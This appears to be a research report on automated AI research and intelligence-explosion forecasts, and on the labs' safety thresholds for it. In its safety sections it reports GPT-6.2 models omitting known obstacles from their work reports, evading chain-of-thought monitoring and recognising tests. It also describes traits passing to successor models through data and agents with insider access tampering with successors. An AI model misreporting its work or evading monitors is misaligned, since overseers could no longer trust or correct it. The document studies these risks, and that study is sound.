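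Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, which gives reason to doubt that ratio. A different but constant ratio wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's results, but one that changed over time would. A lab could settle more of the question by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to make such an experiment cheaper. They also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

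Chips could also limit what a lab gains from its discoveries. Some evidence suggests that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. But labs may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. If chips became scarce, labs would have a stronger reason to look for algorithms that work well without more chips.

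Agents can't produce chips themselves, but a lab can buy more with the money their work brings in. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), this economic loop reinforces the technological one and can help offset diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loop to be slower. It also depends on where companies can build data centres, and local opposition led to at least 20 American projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

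### Easy gains run out

Even with enough chips, agents may use up the easiest improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The metaphor comes from a common criticism that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit in frontier research.

Some improvements have a fixed limit. If the programs that run calculations on a chip use only half of its capacity, agents can at most double the programs' efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may improve much further. Agents may also be good at improving only one part of the process. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computing power. If agents improve one part until it needs almost no computing power, the total falls by almost half, then stops falling until they can improve the other part.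 Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which could look like the start of runaway growth while it lasted.

Running more agents may not solve this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that agents working in parallel can solve more problems in the same time, but that adding agents helps much less with harder problems. In the experiments he examines, those gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. This would mean a low λ in Jones's equation. Naam says there are fewer experiments than he would like and the returns may change.

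The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, is more optimistic. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well, in which persistence and connecting ideas from different fields uncover many easy gains. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and around the clock. If he is right, agents could find a great many small improvements before there were none left.

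Patel's comparison works best for ideas that agents can test cheaply, as in Anthropic's alignment experiments, because working 50 times as fast doesn't make a full-size test any cheaper.

The loop could also run short of data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write many mathematics problems, keep those with correct answers and train the next model on them. This is much harder in fields where answers are hard to check. The loop might therefore speed up progress only in what Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow" capabilities. Models would rapidly get better at optimising training code but improve more slowly at other valuable work. A narrow system might still discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

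### Training runs and human approval

A lab also has to wait for each new model to finish training. In the example with *r* = 2, the fifth doubling takes about six weeks and the tenth about eight days. If every doubling required a pretraining run that lasted months, progress could not be that fast.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time it takes to go around the loop once the "generation time". It shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time approaches zero. But progress can still accelerate while the generation time stays the same. If each generation took six months and the first three multiplied efficiency by two, four and eight, efficiency would be 64 times as high after 18 months.

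Labs can also shorten the time between models. If training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can train the same model in half the time. It can improve post-training, or the software around the model, without a new pretraining run. The length of training runs is therefore a strong argument against an intelligence explosion within days, but a weak one against acceleration over several years.

Human review is harder to speed up. If people spend five days approving changes in a 100-day development cycle, automating everything else can make the cycle at most 20 times as fast. Agents could review each other's work, but Claude's automated reviews can't yet replace human ones. People could also approve only the largest decisions, such as which changes go into a full-size training run. That would save time, but they would have to trust the agents' account of all the earlier work.

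A lab may choose to accept the delay from human review. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity warns against restricting the use of AI in AI research too broadly, but calls it "a bad idea" to let AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. The slowdown from review would then depend partly on how much control people want to keep.

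### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available evidence into one condition for a "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that progress keeps speeding up without more human labour, chips or other outside inputs:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *e* is how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort, and *c* is how strongly the index responds to software efficiency. They take *r* as 1 and *c* as about 6.5, so *e* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point must make research more than about 15% more productive.

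With *c* at 6.5, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If each point adds about 15% to research productivity, those 4.5 points roughly double it. When *r* is 1, twice the research effort is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take as long as the last, and anything more makes it shorter.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff later estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

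Even this may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff very probably overestimated the gain, and people are only one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If researchers' contribution to research effort matched that share, a fourfold gain in their productivity would multiply total effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is about 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop needs.

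But 9% is an average over more than a year, and whether progress accelerates now depends on how much the next point adds. Anthropic's later staff polls suggest that the gain rose from four to 12 times. If that is right, the model would have had to improve by more than seven points to keep the recent average below 15% per point. The polls are too informal to establish that Anthropic has crossed that threshold, but the result could change quickly if later measurements confirmed even part of the increase.

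Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026) about an earlier version of the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The threshold is also sensitive to *r*. Each index point would have to add only about 8% if *r* were 2, which is less than their rough estimate of the current effect, but about 22% if *r* were 0.7.

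Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, where he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to become able to improve itself without human help, but thinks diminishing returns would still prevent a runaway unless someone made a major conceptual breakthrough.

Naam also thinks benchmarks exaggerate how close agents are to working alone. OpenAI's agents completed without help only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. From January to July 2026, they reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He admits the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable.

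The gap is good evidence that OpenAI's agents still need people, but it doesn't show how much the agents speed up those people's research. An agent that needs one correction in a four-hour task fails Naam's test, yet it may save a researcher most of an afternoon. Naam wrote in September, before OpenAI reported that its agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled between March and October. He also argued that there was no sign of faster progress, but that was before METR's report on Anthropic. His case now depends more on diminishing returns, and the published estimates of *r* are too uncertain to show whether he is right about them.

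## When do forecasters expect the milestone?

Published forecasts of when AI will take over AI research, or match people at all mental work, range from early 2027 to the middle of the century. Forecasters disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development, but they are also predicting different events, so their dates can be far apart without contradicting each other.

### Which event?

The AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit, forecasts dates for several milestones on the way to AI that builds its own successor. One is an automated coder, a milestone that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Another is a superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the point where a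 company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

Both definitions compare AI alone with people alone. A company could reach either point and keep its staff, because people working with AI might still do better than AI by itself.

In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes a system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that you could ask such a system for a better version of itself and it would make one "completely autonomously". The first successor made this way might be a small model, which Clark thought could happen within a year or two, so this milestone could come before or after the superhuman researcher.

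*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 others, discusses when AI could automate research projects that take people months. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, lists other events people have in mind, such as the point after which humans can no longer change course.

General human-level AI, or AGI, covers far more than AI research. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, requires only that AI be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

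| Event | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | thezvi, November 2026 | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Months-long research projects | Hinton, Bengio and others, September 2026 | Mid-2028, on tentative extrapolations |
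| Successor built without people | Clark, May 2026 | 30% by 2027, over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Successor built without people | Clark, October 2026 | 2027 now more likely than 2028 |
| General human-level AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| General human-level AI | Alexander, June 2026 | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| General human-level AI | Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade away |
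| General human-level AI | FRI's panel, April–May 2026 | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project assumes in setting its latest dates that nobody deliberately slows development. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 shows that this assumption can be wrong, so the real dates could be later even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

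### Clark's case from benchmarks

In May, Clark put the chance of a successor built without people at over 60% by the end of 2028 and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, at 30% by 2027. He based his estimate on public evidence, including many of the tests described earlier. On SWE-Bench, which asks AI to fix real faults in software projects, the best score had risen from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Agents had also become much better at reproducing papers, speeding up training code and fine-tuning small models. Clark accepts that every benchmark has flaws, but gives weight to the fact that they all show improvement. He concluded that AI could already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it wasn't clear how much of the research it could do.

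Clark argues that AI systems that can do the engineering could build a successor because most progress is incremental, an argument Anthropic also makes. He thinks even uncreative systems could therefore improve themselves, though more slowly. He also expects models to become more creative if scaling trends continue, but in May he had little evidence for this. A team had directed a Gemini model at about 700 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, and the team considered one of them interesting.

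Agreement among the benchmarks is weaker support for Clark's date than it seems, because nearly all of them test agents on problems that people have chosen. More tests of this kind can't show that agents would choose the right problem themselves.

NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that by October Clark had changed his mind and thought full RSI was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He based this on new AI results in mathematics that looked creative and on TasteVal, P-Zero Research's test of research judgement. TasteVal gives a model one of eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model proposes experiments, a standard coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results.

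Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reports that P-Zero compared 20 models with the best attempts of 24 specialists. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human result with less than half the experimental computing power. By this measure, the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

These results suggest that better judgement could partly make up for a shortage of chips. But the quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. The tasks were also designed to give quick, easily checked results, and the models didn't choose the problem or train a successor. TasteVal therefore supports Clark on judgement within a project, but not on the choice of project.

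### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used three methods to estimate when an automated coder would arrive (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One extrapolates METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Another extrapolates the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much revenue an automated coder would bring in, then estimate when a company would reach that amount.

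They prefer a third method, based on coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a lab's software engineers. They assume that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. This gives:

months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

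Counting from August 2026, the forecasters' calculation puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028. That date depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date becomes November 2027. With a present uplift of 1.2, the upper figure from METR's repeat of its developer experiment, it becomes May 2029, though METR thought 1.2 was too low.

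Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its authors may have unconsciously picked values that fit their existing views. The agreement between the methods is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be.

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's November report on Anthropic that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

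They also tried simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, and its staff's estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. All six authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, before OpenAI's March 2028 target for a researcher that still works under supervision.

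The revision rests mainly on one report about one company. If Anthropic's overall acceleration were only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speedup of about 1.2 times, and the case for the new date would be much weaker. The February date also moves later if the model has to match an estimated AI speedup of 1.2 times in May. thezvi thinks some people are overreacting, and notes that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the forecast date a lot.

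### The paper by Hinton, Bengio and others

The September paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and experts who think AI research could be fully automated within a few years. Its 22 authors include Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, who signed in a personal capacity.

董 describes a paper's case for a possible intelligence explosion in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. According to the paper, a leading company's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least several million top human researchers, while its research staff numbers in the thousands. The paper's central estimates of the returns to research, *r*, are about 1.2 to 1.9, based on studies of three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and those returns held,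 the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

These values of *r* are all above the line between acceleration and slowdown, while the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected fall on both sides of it. The authors also acknowledge that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent the explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The signatures show that senior people at competing companies take the possibility seriously. But the paper relies partly on those companies' own figures, including Anthropic's 26%, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

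### Why others expect it later

Alexander sees an even chance of AGI by 2034. He thinks AI may be harder to improve near the top of the human range, where there is less training data, or may lack the memory and continuous learning that many jobs need. He also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. RSI is one of the largest unknowns in his forecast, because nobody knows what happens when a lab has far more research talent than chips. He thinks progress could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

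Karpathy's estimate that AGI is another decade away may no longer reflect his view. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that Karpathy made the estimate in late October 2025 and that in December, after trying new coding agents, he described a "magnitude 9 earthquake" in programming. Karpathy had clearly changed his mind about coding agents, but he didn't give a new date for AGI in that remark.

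FRI's panel gives the latest dates, partly because its definition is demanding. An AI could do all of a lab's research and still not qualify because it couldn't match good professionals in some unrelated office job. The panel's median of 2050 is therefore poor evidence against an automated AI researcher in the next few years.

Naam disputes the early dates more directly, using data on the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time. He finds that this length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 (the AI Futures Project's first scenario) or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He thinks forecasters should now rely on such workplace data instead of benchmarks.

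But workplace data also depends on which tasks staff choose to delegate. The AI Futures Project's preferred measure, uplift, avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, but it relies on staff's reports of their own productivity, which METR's experiment found unreliable. Both sides use biased measures, and much of their disagreement about the next two years comes from which measure they choose.

### What experts expected in 2025

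METR's August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, shows what forecasters thought before most of this evidence existed. Working with FRI, METR questioned eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. It asked whether some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, three times the earlier pace. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. For example, if a model is trained with twice the computing power, using algorithms that need half as much to get the same result, that counts as a fourfold increase.

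The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to imagine that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The specialists' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Success on day-long tasks would have changed the estimates little, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

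The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the specialists' was above 18% for each. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration. With only 18 participants, the study is now mainly a record of opinion at the time. METR later estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times at Anthropic, which is well short of threefold and covers only one company.

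### How earlier forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. In its AI 2027 scenario, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion occurs late that year, according to the group's *Our first project*. Alexander, who worked on the scenario, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the explosion had already moved to 2028 and that other team members expected it even later.

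In December 2025, the project's new model forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the project had previously forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. 一色's Japanese article on the model, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives May 2031 as the model's central date for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's own median was late 2029, and in April 2026 he brought it forward to mid-2028.

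In their August update, the forecasters judged that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the speed in AI 2027. As far as they knew, China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted. But by November, Lifland and colleagues thought METR's estimate put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the scenario. A year earlier, they had lowered their estimate of the speedup before full automation, but it turned out larger than they expected.

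These forecasts can change quickly. In August, Eli Lifland wrote that he had been right to expect a superhuman coder later than the project's original model predicted. By November, he had moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, from about 2030 to 2027.

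## Why do the labs' safety policies treat it as a threshold?

A lab has to decide in advance what it will do if AI takes over its research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the lab says it will add safeguards or stop. Most of these thresholds concern direct harm, such as help with making a biological weapon. All three policies also have thresholds for AI research. The labs and their critics worry about what a better training recipe could lead to, even though it hurts nobody by itself.

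### Safeguards could arrive too late

OpenAI argues in its policy that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, new abilities and risks could appear faster than the company can find and control them. Sarma and colleagues extend this worry to governments and other institutions, which may adapt more slowly than the labs.

Suppose a lab learns from its tests that a model will have a dangerous ability in a year, and the safeguard takes nine months to build. The lab has three months to spare. If progress becomes twice as fast, the lab gets only six months' warning, and the model has the ability three months before the safeguard is ready. But if AI also halves the time needed to build the safeguard, the lab is still ready in time. The argument therefore depends on whether safety work speeds up as much as the rest of AI research.

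AI agents can do some safety work quickly. Chen and colleagues' agents needed half an hour of training to test each idea for correcting a fault in a small model. Other safeguards depend on people. Outside testers need time with a model, software companies need time to repair the security holes it finds, and a legislature can take years to pass a law.

OpenAI's recent experience with its models' cyber capabilities shows how little time a lab may have. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities, one level above GPT-5.6 Sol's. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

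GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its restrictions so much that the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted security work. Nobody has shown that AI-run research caused this jump, so it isn't evidence of a runaway. But OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards twice in about three months, and it would have less time to do so if progress sped up.

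### People could lose track of how models are made

Today, someone at a lab can usually explain why the team changed a training recipe. If agents proposed the changes and other agents approved them, a lab could end up with a model whose training nobody there could explain. If the model then misbehaved, the lab's staff wouldn't know which change to undo.

Agents keep better records than people, but a lab still needs people to read those records and agents to write them honestly. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A research agent with this habit might report that a new data filter raised the chemistry scores without mentioning that one of the checks had failed, and a busy reviewer would approve the filter.

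OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks this monitoring already has little value where it matters most, or soon will. He accepts that for now it can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if monitors watch both the model's reasoning and its actions.

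This is a good reason to keep people involved in the work, but it doesn't identify a threshold. A lab can lose track gradually, by approving more changes and reading less about each one.

### A flaw could pass to later models

A model can influence its successor by writing training data, grading the successor's answers or writing the code that trains it. If the older model has a fault, such as telling people what they want to hear, it may write examples that teach the fault or give high grades to answers that show it.

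People may not be able to see the fault in the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers. The second model became fond of owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so a lab may avoid this problem if it pretrains a successor from scratch rather than continuing to post-train the same base model.

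Whether a flaw fades or grows depends on how much of it each model passes on. In a simple model, a flaw of size *f* has this size after *n* generations:

flaw = *f* × *gⁿ*

After five generations, about a third of the flaw remains if *g* is 0.8, but the flaw is two and a half times as large if *g* is 1.2. Real flaws won't follow a fixed multiplier, but the calculation shows why checks between generations matter. They can keep *g* below one for faults the lab knows how to test for. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote data that reduced ten known faults in a stronger model. The danger comes from faults nobody has thought to test for, especially if the flawed model also helps write the tests.

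### Agents have insider access, and one lab could pull ahead

Sarma and colleagues' warning about research agents with access to a lab's code, data and models already applies, so it is a reason for controls now. More capable agents make the problem worse because they can do more with the same access. They are also more valuable to steal, because someone who copied the weights of a good research agent could use it to do the work of a research staff, if they had the chips to run it.

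An automated lab might also pull further ahead of its competitors. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another, and AI then doubles the leader's pace for a year while the follower's stays the same. The leader makes two years' worth of progress and the follower makes one, so the lead grows from three months to 15. A lab that far ahead could slow down to work on safety and still keep its lead, but it could also gain more economic or military power than any company has had.

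There is little sign of this so far. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its own pace, but the public frontier has not risen any faster. Competitors also copy ideas and hire each other's staff. OpenAI sells access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, so other developers can use it for their own research. The argument would be much stronger if a lab kept its best research agents to itself.

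### What 25 researchers thought

Semafor reported that all but two of 25 AI experts said automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and that 20 of them rated the risk "severe and urgent". The numbers match those in a study by Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

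Nearly all of them agreed that an explosion was possible, but this doesn't show how likely they thought it was. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading labs. This may be because lab staff can see unpublished work, or because people who expect AI to advance very quickly are more likely to join a lab. The sample is too small to separate these explanations.

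Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve more of the AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, the public would not see the models most relevant to the risk of one lab pulling ahead. The participants were split on whether regulators should set "red lines" that developers may not cross, but almost all favoured more transparency.

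### Is there really a threshold?

Kayla Blomquist argued, about the "last" model built by humans, that labs will hand over their work gradually. If so, no single day counts as the milestone. Engineers have used AI to help design AI for years. Each new agent takes over a little more of the work, and a lab can look at the results of each step before going further. On this view, setting a threshold exaggerates the importance of one step and may make the earlier ones look safe.

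But gradual steps may not have equal effects. By Amdahl's law, cutting people's share of the work from 10% to 1% raises the limit on the lab's speedup from 10 times to 100 times. If people do none of the work, they no longer limit its speed, though the supply of chips still does. So automating the last few tasks could matter far more than automating the many before them.

A safety policy also doesn't need a natural dividing line. A river rises gradually, but a town still has to choose the water level at which to evacuate. The gradualists are right that nobody will be able to name the day AI began to build its successors. A lab still needs a rule for when to stop, but their argument shows that the rule should apply well before full automation and that the lab needs more than one level.

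### What the three policies require

The table shows the thresholds for AI research in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), and version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Policy and level | Threshold | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet the company's High standard |
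| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown either by an agent better than human research scientists or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
| Anthropic, automated research | The model can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in key fields, including AI | A more comprehensive risk report |
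| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security for the weights, and a review of the safety case before release |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | Still stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

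OpenAI uses automated tests and, where those aren't enough, closer studies by experts. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included tests in which the model had to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff and solve problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. An internal safety group reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

The halt at OpenAI's Critical level is the strictest requirement in the table, but it may not last long. The framework sets the same rule for critical cyber capabilities. When GPT-6 Astra reached that level, OpenAI required stronger safeguards during development and before release, and the model went on sale in September. OpenAI writes the standard itself and can continue once it decides it has met that standard.

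Anthropic's earlier policy set one threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one at a dramatic acceleration of progress. Version 3 combines the two and drops the company's promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and regular risk reports, in which it argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. If it becomes less confident that its models can't yet automate key research, it must produce more comprehensive reports.

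Google DeepMind tests its models for early warning signs, and for Gemini 4 Argon it also relied on the staff survey described earlier. The acceleration level applies only after people have used a model to speed up progress, so a lab can't confirm that it has crossed the level until research is already moving faster. That is late if safeguards are meant to be ready beforehand. Anthropic's measure of acceleration has the same weakness. OpenAI's Critical level partly avoids this, because an agent that outdoes human research scientists would count before it had changed the pace of progress.

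The labs also disagree about how much acceleration is dangerous. Anthropic treats a sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI as serious, while OpenAI's Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. The baselines differ too, so a lab could choose the one that makes its speedup look smaller.

All three policies make allowances for what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind says that how far it follows its own recommendations may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, and Anthropic dropped its pause because of the same concern. If every lab waits for the others, none of these policies will slow the labs as a group.

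### OpenAI's November rating

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement but GPT-6.2 Sol does not. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports Astra's High rating. According to OpenAI, none of the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) had reached this level.

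OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first such model that it is "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached the level earlier. The company had announced its automated research intern ten weeks before, when its most capable public model, GPT-6 Astra, did not have the rating. Matching an intern is a lower bar than matching a mid-career engineer, so both statements can be true, but the two levels are hard to tell apart.

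The card includes a group of tests specifically for the High level, further assessments for information only, and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's figures on how its staff use agents give a more practical idea of the level. In October, agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours without help. That rate would be too low for a mid-career engineer, but a researcher can run 16 agents at once and use whatever they get right, so together they might still be worth as much as a good assistant. The threshold concerns the effect on research, which OpenAI has to estimate.

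The safeguards mostly concern OpenAI's own use of Astra. According to Infobae, the company evaluated the model's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research environments before extending the model's internal use in Codex. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. These measures fit the risk, since an agent inside the lab has the best opportunity to tamper with a successor. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra is at the High level, but doesn't expect the measures to be enough "if it mattered most".

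The High rating didn't delay sales, and subscribers to several ChatGPT plans got Astra on launch day. The rating also doesn't require OpenAI to slow its research, so the company can use Astra to develop the model that might reach Critical.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6

In its first risk report under version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how the company reached this conclusion.

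Anthropic's models had near-perfect scores on most of its tests of autonomous work, and such scores can't distinguish a model that could replace a researcher from one that is merely very good at the tests. So Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it.

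Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It said this person was "clearly answering something different", but METR thought the claim about all 16 was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

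METR also found a significant problem with the answer options, because the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance". Fifteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as fifteen who put it at 1%, although a lab should be alarmed by the first estimate and reassured by the second. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own earlier experiment with software developers.

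The survey may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level that a positive result would trigger, and the table with the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, and treated the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor issues.

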